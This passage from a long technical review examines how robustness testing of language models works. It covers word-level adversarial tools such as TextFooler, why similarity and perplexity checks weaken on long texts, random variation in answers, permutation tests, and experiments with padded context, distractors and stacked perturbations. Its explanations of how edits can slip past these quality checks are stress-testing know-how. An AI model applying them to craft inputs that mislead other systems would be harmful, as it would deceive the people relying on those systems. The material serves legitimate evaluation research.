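A 10 percent limit on changed words allows 2,000 changes in a 20,000-word contract, which could be enough to alter every price, date and "not" in it. Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem, because changing "may" to "must" in one clause alters 0.005 percent of the words and can reverse the correct answer to a question about that clause.

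Perplexity has the same weakness. ABFS uses the standard formula

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words)),

where n is the number of words and p is the probability that a language model gives to each word. Suppose a swap puts in a word that is 1,000 times less likely than the original, and the other probabilities stay the same. The sum changes by log 1,000, or about 6.9, whatever the length, but the formula then divides that by n.

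Similarity scores compare two embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. Suppose the embedding of an n-word text is the average of one vector per word, and the vectors are of equal length and unrelated to each other. Replacing one word then gives a similarity of (n − 1)/n. Real embedding models are more complicated, so the last column of this table shows only the direction of the effect.

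| Words in the text | Share changed by one swap | Perplexity, if it was 50 before | Similarity in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5% | 59.4 | 0.975 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 51.8 | 0.995 |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 50.02 | 0.99995 |

In the simple model, the strict 0.98 threshold would reject one unrelated word in the 40-word text but accept 400 in the 20,000-word text.

Chiang and Lee found the same effect with a real embedding model, even on news items that average 39 words. Similarity scores were much higher when they compared whole items than when they compared only the 15 words around each swap. TextFooler, BAE and CLARE use a window of that size, so their scores don't rise with text length. BERT-Attack, another of the nine tools in the reader survey, compares the whole text.

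A window is therefore the better choice for long documents, but it still misses antonym substitutions and edits that matter only because of text elsewhere in the document. For example, replacing "vendor" with "seller" looks harmless within a 15-word window, but it changes the contract if page two defines them as different companies.

The label of a long text may be harder to change, so weaker safeguards don't necessarily produce more false failures. Reviewers usually give their verdict several times in a 200-word review, so a few bad synonyms rarely reverse it. The ratings collected by Morris and colleagues show no trend with length, and readers scored the altered IMDB reviews slightly higher than the much shorter MR sentences. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel altered texts, it kept the original label far more often for Yelp and IMDB reviews than for MR sentences.

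That protection depends on the task. Whether a tenant may keep a dog, for example, may depend on one sentence of a 20,000-word lease. The rest of the lease then does nothing to protect the correct answer, but it still dilutes the similarity score. The risk of false failures is probably greatest on tasks like this, and the studies of film and restaurant reviews don't measure it.

Human checks also take longer as texts grow. Morris and colleagues also asked people to tell real texts from altered ones, but used only MR because the longer texts, which were reviews of a few hundred words, would have taken too much time. At 240 words a minute, reading a 20,000-word document takes 83 minutes. If ten people each read 100 such documents, they would need about 1,400 hours in total, even without reading the originals. Showing readers only the edited passages would be much quicker, but would miss the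 same problems as the 15-word window.

### How randomness produces false failures

Random variation in an LLM's answers can also look like an effect of the edit. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time, and an edit has no effect on that rate. If the tester runs each version once, the chance that one answer is right and the other wrong is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent.

Many tools first drop the items that the model gets wrong before any edit. 10 percent of the remaining items would still appear to fail.

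Racharak and colleagues' results probably contain some of this variation. They report the models' accuracy on the original inputs separately for each type of edit, although the originals are the same each time. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 45 to 47 of the 50 chat messages right. Gemini got 38 to 40 of the 50 questions right. More individual answers may have changed than these totals show, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o failed 6 to 8 of the 50 tests for each type of edit to the chat messages, so a few random changes could account for a noticeable part of the result.

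A search is more likely than a single comparison to produce a false success, because each query is another chance for a random error. If each query has an independent 2 percent chance of error, 100 queries produce at least one error 87 percent of the time. Longer texts need longer searches, so the risk grows with length. With ten synonyms per word, a ranked search tries up to 400 altered versions of a 40-word text and 200,000 of a 20,000-word text. Keeping the risk of a false success below 5 percent would require an error rate below about one in 7,800 queries for the short text and one in 3.9 million for the long one.

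Real errors are less evenly spread. A model is likely to be more erratic when its confidence is low, and a search that lowers its confidence step by step leads to such texts. The risk may therefore be low at the start of a search and much higher near the end.

Running the final test case three more times would remove most of these false successes, since an error that occurs 2 percent of the time has only about 8 chances in a million of occurring in all three runs. Repetition also shows how often a real failure happens. If an edit makes the model wrong 40 percent of the time, a single query will miss the problem 60 percent of the time, and a report that gives only "pass" or "fail" will be misleading whichever result it gives.

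### Comparing whole sets of answers

Repeated runs are simple to compare when the answer is a label, because the tester can count the errors. Free text is harder to compare because two runs will rarely use the same words, even when they give the same advice. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method for free text called distribution-based perturbation analysis, which tests whether an edit has changed the answers by more than their normal variation.

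1. Run the original prompt k times and the altered prompt k times. With k = 20, this takes 40 queries.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding and calculate two sets of similarities. The first compares the original answers with each other, which gives 190 pairs and shows how much they vary anyway. The second compares each original answer with each altered one, which gives 400 pairs.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets are. Rauba and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum. The result is the effect size.
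4. Pool the 40 answers, split them at random into two groups of 20, and calculate the effect size again. Repeat this many times. If the edit made no difference, the real grouping should look much like the random ones.

The last step is a permutation test. Its result is a p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the edit did nothing:

p = (1 + number of random splits with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of splits).

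If 11 of 999 random splits match or exceed the real effect, p is 0.012. Shuffling reuses answers the tester already has, so it needs no further queries. It shuffles the answers rather than the similarities because each answer appears in many pairs, so the similarities are not independent.

In the main experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" before a healthcare question. They expected medical roles to leave the answers much the same and non-medical roles to change them. With GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, while two of the four non-medical roles did.

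An appendix reports the same experiment with prompts of 100 to 900 tokens. The table shows how many roles had a significant effect (p < 0.05) at each length.

| Prompt length in tokens | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 200 | 1 | 4 |
| 300 | 0 | 4 |
| 400 | 0 | 2 |
| 500 | 0 | 2 |
| 600 | 3 | 2 |
| 700 | 0 | 2 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 | 0 | 0 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that changes are harder to detect in longer contexts. The two longest settings support that, but detection did not decline steadily with length. Five of the eight roles had a significant effect at 600 tokens, compared with two at 100. With 72 tests and no correction, chance alone would produce three or four significant results. The appendix omits the model's name, the number of answers per prompt and the material used to lengthen the prompts. The longest setting, 900 tokens, is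 fewer than 700 words, so the experiment can't show what happens in a long document.

The missing effects at 800 and 900 tokens have at least two possible explanations. A short instruction may have less influence on the model when it is a small part of the prompt, which would be a real gain in stability. Or it may still change the answers, but by too little for the test to detect with that many samples. More samples per prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.

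The main drawback is the extra queries. Embedding 100 million tokens cost between $2 and $13 at OpenAI's prices in January 2025, and Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that generating the answers costs far more. With k = 20, checking one edit to a 20,000-word document requires the model to read 800,000 words. This adds little to a full ranked search, in which the model could read 4.4 billion words. Testing every candidate this way during the search would multiply the number of queries by about 20, so the method is better suited to confirming the search's final result.

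Confirming a reported failure requires fresh answers, because a search picks out the version that happened to look worst, and the answers that led to its selection are biased. A tester who checks many edits also needs a stricter significance threshold. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 100 edits, 0.05 becomes 0.0005, and the tester needs more samples to detect the same effect.

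The method can't show whether an answer has become worse, because it doesn't compare answers with a correct one. If a model had to comment on the market report, changing "boosting" to "dampening" would probably have a significant effect, as it should. The result also depends on the embedding model. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with three other embedding models. If changing "prescribe" to "do not prescribe" in a long answer barely changes its embedding, the test may miss a dangerous change. A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove that the edit had no effect.

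Rauba and colleagues account for correctness by having the tester decide in advance which edits should change a model's answer. In a second experiment, they asked models for advice on preventing heart disease in fictional patients. A new name should not affect the advice, but a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group should. A good model changes its advice only when the edit should matter. The ranking of the models depended on how many false alarms the tester would accept, with Phi-3 doing best at a limit of 1 percent and Mistral-7B at 5 percent. Someone with medical knowledge still has to sort the edits.

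## Experiments that vary only the length of the context

These experiments keep a question and its evidence fixed, add irrelevant text around them and record how often the model still answers correctly. This mostly avoids the false failures that bad synonyms cause, since a maths problem has the same solution when ten pages of Shakespeare are placed before it. The experiments can find failures that TextFooler and ABFS do not test for, because those tools leave the length of the input almost unchanged. Of the five RITFIS tools, StressTest is the closest to this method, since it can add distracting statements.

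### Questions that need one fact or several

In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (March 2026), Dhara and Sheth tested GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 200 questions from each of two datasets, SQuAD and HotpotQA. In SQuAD, the answer is a phrase in a single passage. HotpotQA has multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts from several documents.

For each question, the researchers kept a window of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer. They then added passages from other questions in the same dataset before it until the context reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, leaving out any passage that contained the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

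| Model | Dataset | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA | 57.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | HotpotQA | 50.5% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | SQuAD | 63.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | SQuAD | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 52.0% |

Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 27 points for GPT-4.1 and 24.5 points for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 6.5 and 2.5 points on SQuAD. The abstract describes the HotpotQA loss as nearly twice as large as the SQuAD loss, but it is about four times as large for GPT-4.1 and ten times for GPT-4.1 mini. With 200 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the SQuAD losses may be due to chance.

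More than half of the loss on HotpotQA came from the first 256 extra tokens, or about 190 words. Between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, accuracy hardly changed. That doesn't fit the simple explanation that Dhara and Sheth offer, in which the evidence gets attention in proportion to its share of the context. If a question needs k pieces of evidence, the chance of success would be proportional to

(s/L)^k,

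where s is the length of the evidence and L is the length of the context. Going from 256 to 2,048 tokens would cut the chance to an eighth for one fact and to a sixty-fourth for two. In fact, accuracy on HotpotQA roughly halved. The formula correctly predicts that multi-hop questions suffer more, but it greatly overstates the loss.

The 256-token evidence window may also explain part of the difference. It contains the answer but may not include every document that a HotpotQA question depends on. In a short context, a model can sometimes guess correctly because only one name fits the question. Passages from other HotpotQA questions add more names, so some of the drop in performance may come from fewer correct guesses rather than from failures to combine facts.

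### When gains and losses cancel out

A model's average accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When irrelevant text is placed before the questions, 8 of those answers become wrong and 7 of the other 20 become right. Accuracy drops only from 80 to 79 percent, but 15 predictions flip.

A perturbation tool tracks each item separately, so it would report 8 failures out of 80, an attack success rate of 10 percent. Flips that cancel out are therefore a problem for benchmarks that compare two averages. The tools, however, do not count the 7 gains, because they leave out the 20 questions that the model got wrong at the start.

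In July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured these flips in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They placed pseudo-words, which are random strings of three to eight letters, before questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, while Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA have open-ended questions. The main experiment used ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each context. Where possible, the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

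For question i, let sᵢ₀ be the probability of a correct answer without added text and sᵢⱼ the probability with context j. With M contexts, the average change is

Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀.

Instability (INS) is the average size of that change over all N questions, whether it helps or hurts:

INS = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss on the questions that suffer most. With the changes sorted from most negative to most positive, and m equal to K percent of the questions,

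WTD = −(1/m) × (sum of the m lowest values of Δᵢ).

Zhang and colleagues set K to 10. If the answers in the invented example involve no randomness, INS is 15 percent, because 15 of the 100 changes have size one. The worst ten questions are the eight that turned wrong and two that stayed the same, so WTD is 80 percent.

Random variation in the answers inflates both measures. The researchers estimated this noise by comparing batches drawn only from the answers without added text, and subtracted it. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this correction lowered WTD from 36.8 percent to 26.2 percent. The table gives corrected values of INS and WTD for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

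| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy (points) | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6% | 26.2% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | −1.5 | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 12.9% | 0.0 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
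| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | +0.4 | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4% | 11.0% |

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 lost only 2.1 points of accuracy overall, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The researchers also picked the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half. The loss was 29.0 percent for GPT-5.4 and 12.0 percent for GPT-5.5, so selecting the worst results does not fully explain the effect.

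Other models varied more. WTD reached 53.2 percent for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, although the model's average accuracy fell by only 3 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on the same questions.

INS can still miss some instability because it averages over the contexts before taking the size of the change. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half of the time without added text, every time with five of the ten contexts, and never with the other five. The average change in accuracy is zero, so the question adds nothing to INS, even though the context determines whether the model answers correctly.

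### Length changes which questions fail

Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the pseudo-word contexts on MMLU-Pro, using 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Ten tokens were enough to cause measurable instability. Longer contexts generally increased it, but while WTD for GPT-5.4 kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100.

The set of affected questions also changed with length. The researchers calculated the correlation between the changes at two lengths, where 1 would mean the same pattern across questions and 0 would mean no relationship.

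| Lengths compared | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 tokens | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 10 and 10,000 tokens | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Knowing which questions fail after ten pseudo-words therefore helps little in predicting which will fail after 10,000. Noise lowers such correlations, but it probably doesn't explain values this low, because when the researchers split the answers at 10,000 tokens into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for GPT-5.5.

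The affected questions also differed between models, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. A tester therefore can't identify the fragile questions at one length on one model and reuse the list for other lengths or models. Ambiguous wording had almost no relationship with the changes, so the questions didn't appear to be defective. Results tended to change more, in either direction, on questions that GPT-5.4 already answered inconsistently.

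Given the ten-token result, a failure found by a tool that inserts words may come from the extra tokens rather than from the meaning of the inserted words. Inserting the same number of pseudo-words in the same place would help distinguish these causes.

### Length, distraction and position

Adding text to an input makes it longer, moves the evidence to a different position, and may introduce passages that the model mistakes for evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these effects using two small open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion).

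The researchers put the evidence at the start, the question at the end and filler in between. To check that a model could still find the evidence, they asked it in a separate run to repeat the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama did so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2 percent.

Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting:

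- Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the losses, but accuracy still fell by at least 7 percent on every task at 30,000 tokens.
- Putting the spaces before the evidence kept the evidence next to the question. Accuracy fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral.
- Masking the filler prevented the model from attending to it at all. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 86.1 to 66.5 percent. On a task that only required adding three numbers from a list, it fell from 97 to 47 percent.

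The paper concludes that length alone harms performance, but none of these tests isolates length completely. Masked filler can't distract the model, but it still puts 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question. Putting spaces before the evidence removes that gap, but the model can still attend to the spaces. Putting masked filler before the evidence would remove both problems, but Llama and Mistral encode positions relative to each other, so their calculations would be almost the same as for the short prompt. The harm the paper attributes to length probably comes from a mixture of distance and extra tokens that compete for attention.

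Other work supports position as a separate cause. In *Shuffle the Context*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on a retrieval task with the length fixed at 64,000 tokens depended on where the answer was. They trained a model to make the same predictions with and without an artificial gap in the middle of the position numbers, leaving the words unchanged. This raised the average score of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on RULER, a set of long-context tests, from 57.25 to 69.29 percent at 64,000 tokens.

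Distraction also has an effect separate from that of length. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports that adding more distractors to a context of fixed length lowered the accuracy of a Qwen model. It also found that position had a weaker effect on easier tasks.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, offer a theory of why the number of distractors matters. In their model of a single attention step, the evidence and N distractors each get a score. The evidence's score has a fixed upper limit, and one high-scoring distractor is enough to draw attention away from it. Accuracy is then at most

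a₀ + (1 − a₀) × q^N,

where q is the chance that any one distractor scores too low to interfere and a₀ is the highest accuracy the model can reach when it gives the evidence too little attention. Take a₀ = 0.25, for guessing between four options, and q = 0.999. The limit is 93 percent with 100 distractors, 53 percent with 1,000 and 25 percent with 10,000.

N includes only the distractors that could compete with the evidence, so a few near-copies may do more harm than pages of unrelated prose. In the group's tests at a fixed length, distractors in the same format as the evidence did the most harm. The formula is a simplification because real models have many attention steps and the scores of neighbouring words are not independent.

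### Shorter reasoning after longer inputs

Irrelevant text can also shorten the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Fall in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 51% |
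| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 14% |

The models whose reasoning shrank most also lost the most accuracy, though five models are too few to establish a rule. In a closer test of two of the models, most of the losses were on medium and hard problems.

The models mostly dismissed the extract in a few words, solved the problem and then did less checking. The plays did not seem to confuse them. To test the drop in checking, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and had the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21 percent of cases with no added text, 26 percent with 128 added tokens and 46 percent with 16,000.

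Shorter reasoning does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. After the researchers trained a small model on examples with irrelevant text, its reasoning was almost as long with 32,000 added tokens as without them, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1 to 93.8 percent.

Reasoning can also protect a model. Zhang and colleagues found that even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced INS and WTD for GPT-5.4, although raising the level from medium to high did not reduce WTD further. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 used slightly more reasoning tokens with the pseudo-words than without them, so the pseudo-words don't shorten every model's reasoning.

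### Models that stay stable

Several newer or larger models lose little accuracy from added text, at least on average. Adding 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 89.6 percent on GPQA both with and without added Shakespeare. Du and colleagues found much smaller losses for GPT-4o than for the open models. With 30,000 spaces added, it lost 7 points on school maths, 1 point on multiple-choice questions and none on adding numbers.

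*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports a similar split between models. The test used spelling questions padded to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens with irrelevant prose, symbols or lists. Gemini models and A.X-4.0 remained fairly stable. Some others did much worse, particularly with English padding, so for them the kind of text mattered as well as the amount.

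Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, shortened long inputs instead of lengthening short ones. Many earlier tests cut text from the middle, which often removes the evidence. On BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts in passages from books, cutting 75 percent of the input from the middle left all the facts in place in fewer than 1 percent of cases. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 92.1 to 30.8 percent, but mostly because the cuts had removed the answer.

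Arjmandi then removed the same share of text but kept every fact. Accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.5 (93.3 to 95.0 percent) and Claude Opus 4.7 (72.5 to 73.3 percent). Two smaller Claude models improved, Haiku 4.5 from 19.6 to 27.9 percent and Sonnet 4.6 from 32.5 to 42.9 percent. Arjmandi attributes the difference to the two stronger models already being at their ceiling.

Context length plausibly has little effect on GPT-5.5, but it seems to affect Opus. On questions that require two facts, Opus scored 90 percent with no filler and 35 to 40 percent with 32,000 tokens of context. It still scored 35 percent when the long version was cut by three-quarters, to about 8,000 tokens. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, but the pattern suggests that most of the drop occurs by that length. Similar scores on two long inputs therefore don't show that a model would do equally well on a short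 one.

Shortening the input can also do harm when nobody knows in advance which parts matter. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compared five open models under four conditions: no evidence, the evidence alone, the full context and a selection of passages chosen by a search system. The main measure is the share of the evidence's benefit that a model keeps:

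(score in context − score with no evidence) / (score with evidence alone − score with no evidence).

If a model scores 10 percent with no evidence, 50 percent with the evidence alone and 40 percent with the full context, it keeps 75 percent of the benefit of having the evidence. Models kept less of this benefit on artificial tasks when the evidence was inside a long input, but on more realistic multi-hop questions they did better with the full context than with the selected passages.

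### Typos and synonyms at several context lengths

None of these experiments runs a word-level search, so they show how models respond to length but only suggest how testing tools would perform. Few studies test the RITFIS claim directly, which would require applying the same typos or synonyms to the same texts at several lengths.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They inserted invisible characters after every character of school maths problems, a much heavier perturbation than a few typos. They also put an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each problem, in versions of about 50, 90 and 210 words. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-30B with reasoning turned on.

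| Invisible characters after each character | No story | 50 words | 90 words | 210 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| One | 57.5% | 56.6% | 44.5% | 22.3% |
| Two | 7.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

The story alone did not lower the score, while adding one invisible character per character lowered it by 38 points. Combining the longest story with the invisible characters lowered it by 73 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects. But Zhuo and colleagues added the characters to the story as well as the problem, so a longer input also contained more noise. Perturbing only the problem would show whether length itself made the noise more harmful.

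*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares typos with fillers such as "um", which lengthen a prompt without damaging its words, to separate the effects of damage and length. It varies the share of words affected from 5 to 30 percent, but not the length of the surrounding context.

A better test could pad the same short texts to 500, 5,000 and 50,000 words and run a tool such as TextFooler twice at each length, once allowing it to change only the original text and once allowing it to change any word. If the success rate of the restricted run fell with length, the model would be harder to fool with those edits. If only the unrestricted run's success rate fell, the tool would be missing failures that the restricted run found.

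The restricted run would also be feasible, because ranking the words of a 40-word text takes about 40 queries, even when that text is inside a 50,000-word document.

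## Experiments that combine several perturbations

When Zhuo and colleagues put a story in front of a maths problem, the story did no harm alone but made invisible characters much more damaging. That extra harm is an interaction, and a simple subtraction measures it. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, perturbation A costs it 5 points and perturbation B costs it 7. Adding the losses predicts a score of 68 percent with both. If the model scores 50 percent, then

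interaction = loss with both − (loss with A + loss with B) = 30 − 12 = 18 points.

A negative interaction means that the pair does less harm than the sum of its parts.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) multiplies success rates instead of adding losses. It treats two perturbations as independent if their combined success rate is the product of their separate rates, so rates of 0.9 and 0.8 predict 0.72 for the pair. The two methods give similar predictions when losses are small, but not when they are large. If two edits each halve a score of 80 percent, adding the losses predicts a score of zero, while multiplying predicts 20 percent.

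Two things can distort the measurement:

- **Order and overwriting.** A paraphrase applied after typos will usually correct them, so the supposed pair is only a paraphrase. In the reverse order, both edits survive.
- **Floor effects.** On a test with four options, guessing scores about 25 percent. If A alone lowers the score from 80 to 45 and B alone lowers it to 40, addition predicts 5 percent. A model that falls to guessing then shows a negative interaction of 20 points, although it has lost all its ability on the test.

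An average can also hide failures that only the pair causes. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, A breaks 5 and B breaks 7, including 4 that A also breaks. The single tests therefore expose 8 fragile questions. If the pair breaks 12, the loss equals the sum of the two single losses, so the interaction is zero. But at least 4 of those 12 questions survived both single tests.

### Single edits and pairs in Brittlebench

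*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four classes of perturbation, 15 in all, to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Word-level edits damage the text itself, padding puts five extra characters at each end of the prompt, augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing rewords the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost under each perturbation, averaged over the six benchmarks, with gains shown as negative figures. On the unaltered questions, the models scored 78.6 and 74.0 percent, respectively.

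| Class | Perturbation | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| | Deleted stop words | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| | Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| | Merged words | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| | Split words | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| | Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Padding | Quotation marks | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| | Spaces | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| | New lines | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Augmentation | Persona | 1.0 | 4.0 |
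| | Emotional phrase | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| | Explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrasing | Different words | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| | Different syntax | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| | Free rewording | −0.1 | 4.6 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be larger than a user would see with more reasoning. The typo setting is also severe, with each word having a 50 percent chance of being misspelt.

The group then split the variation in each model's results into item difficulty and prompt sensitivity. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

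Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The variance between questions reflects their difficulty, and the variance between versions of the same question reflects prompt sensitivity. If a model always gets one question right, always gets another wrong, and gets a third right in half of its versions, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.167 lies between the questions and 0.083 within them. Prompt sensitivity therefore accounts for a third of the total. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. It was around half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. Each model answered each version only once, so the score also includes random variation and is an upper limit on the share due to prompt sensitivity.

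The edits rarely changed the correct answer. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions, each with one of the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words), and found that five had lost crucial information. One kind of failure came from splitting a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94 percent of the time.

Edits that are harmless in a quiz can cause failures in other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level edits cut the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.2 to 0.9 percent. The model copied the misspelled words into its code, which then would not run. This is a real failure if users expect the model to correct the names, but it may not be one if the tests require names that the prompt misspells.

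Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of edits on one model, Qwen3-8B, and one benchmark, MMLU. They applied the two edits in sequence and checked that the second did not overwrite the first. Most pairs did more harm than a single edit, and the worst pair lowered accuracy by about 45 percent. Reversing the order of the edits could change the result substantially.

The paper compares these losses with those from single edits but not with their sum, so it doesn't show how large the interaction was. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the two most harmful edits for this model were quotation marks, with a loss of 16.5 points, and typos, with a loss of 8.5. If the losses on MMLU were similar and the 45 percent is in points, as in the rest of the paper, a rough estimate of the worst pair's interaction is at least 20 points. However, losses from single edits differ between benchmarks. The validity check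 also covered edits only one at a time, and a question with half its words misspelt and its stop words missing may no longer have a clear answer even if each edit alone leaves it readable.

### Pairs and chains in AutoEvoEval

In *AutoEvoEval*, Wu and Liu (2025) report enough detail to calculate the interactions. They defined 22 operations on multiple-choice questions and tested eight models. They tested pairs drawn from four operations on world history questions from MMLU: adding irrelevant options, adding a plausible wrong option, reassigning the option labels and shuffling the options. They conclude that two operations together often lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. The table compares the average loss from each pair, in points, with that sum.

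| Pair | Sum of separate losses | Loss with both | Models that lost more than the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant options, twice | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6 of 8 |
| Irrelevant options, then new labels | 7.9 | 8.6 | 4 of 8 |
| Irrelevant options, then shuffling | 6.8 | 9.5 | 6 of 8 |
| Plausible option, then irrelevant options | 11.4 | 8.6 | 2 of 8 |
| Plausible option, twice | 15.0 | 7.9 | 0 of 8 |

The combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects in 18 of the 40 individual results and, on average, in only two of the five pairs. The claim therefore holds only for some combinations. Adding a second plausible option did little more harm, probably because most of the questions it could affect had already been answered incorrectly. Shuffling after adding irrelevant options did more harm than expected, perhaps because it changed the layout as well as the content.

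GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lost more points than the sum of the separate losses in four of the five pairs of perturbations, and Llama 3.1 in none. Irrelevant options and shuffling together lowered GPT-4's score by 5.5 points, while the sum was 2.5. Irrelevant options with new labels lowered Gemini 1.5's score by 24.5 points, while the sum was 17.7. The scores move in steps of 0.42 points, which implies about 237 questions, so GPT-4's extra loss of 3 points amounts to seven questions and could be chance.

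Longer chains of perturbations produced much larger interactions. One chain replaced the option labels, shuffled the options, inserted stray characters, replaced the correct option with "None of the above" and put the options before the question. This table compares each model's loss under the full chain with the sum of its losses when each of the five changes was applied separately to the same history questions.

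| Model | Score before changes | Sum of separate losses | Loss with the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.2% | 19.0 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.5% | 24.1 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 81.9% | 57.0 | 71.3 |
| GLM-4 | 82.7% | 54.0 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 29.5% | 59.9 | 23.9 |
| Mistral Small | 75.1% | 43.9 | 70.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.7% | 48.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4 | 83.1% | 58.7 | 68.4 |

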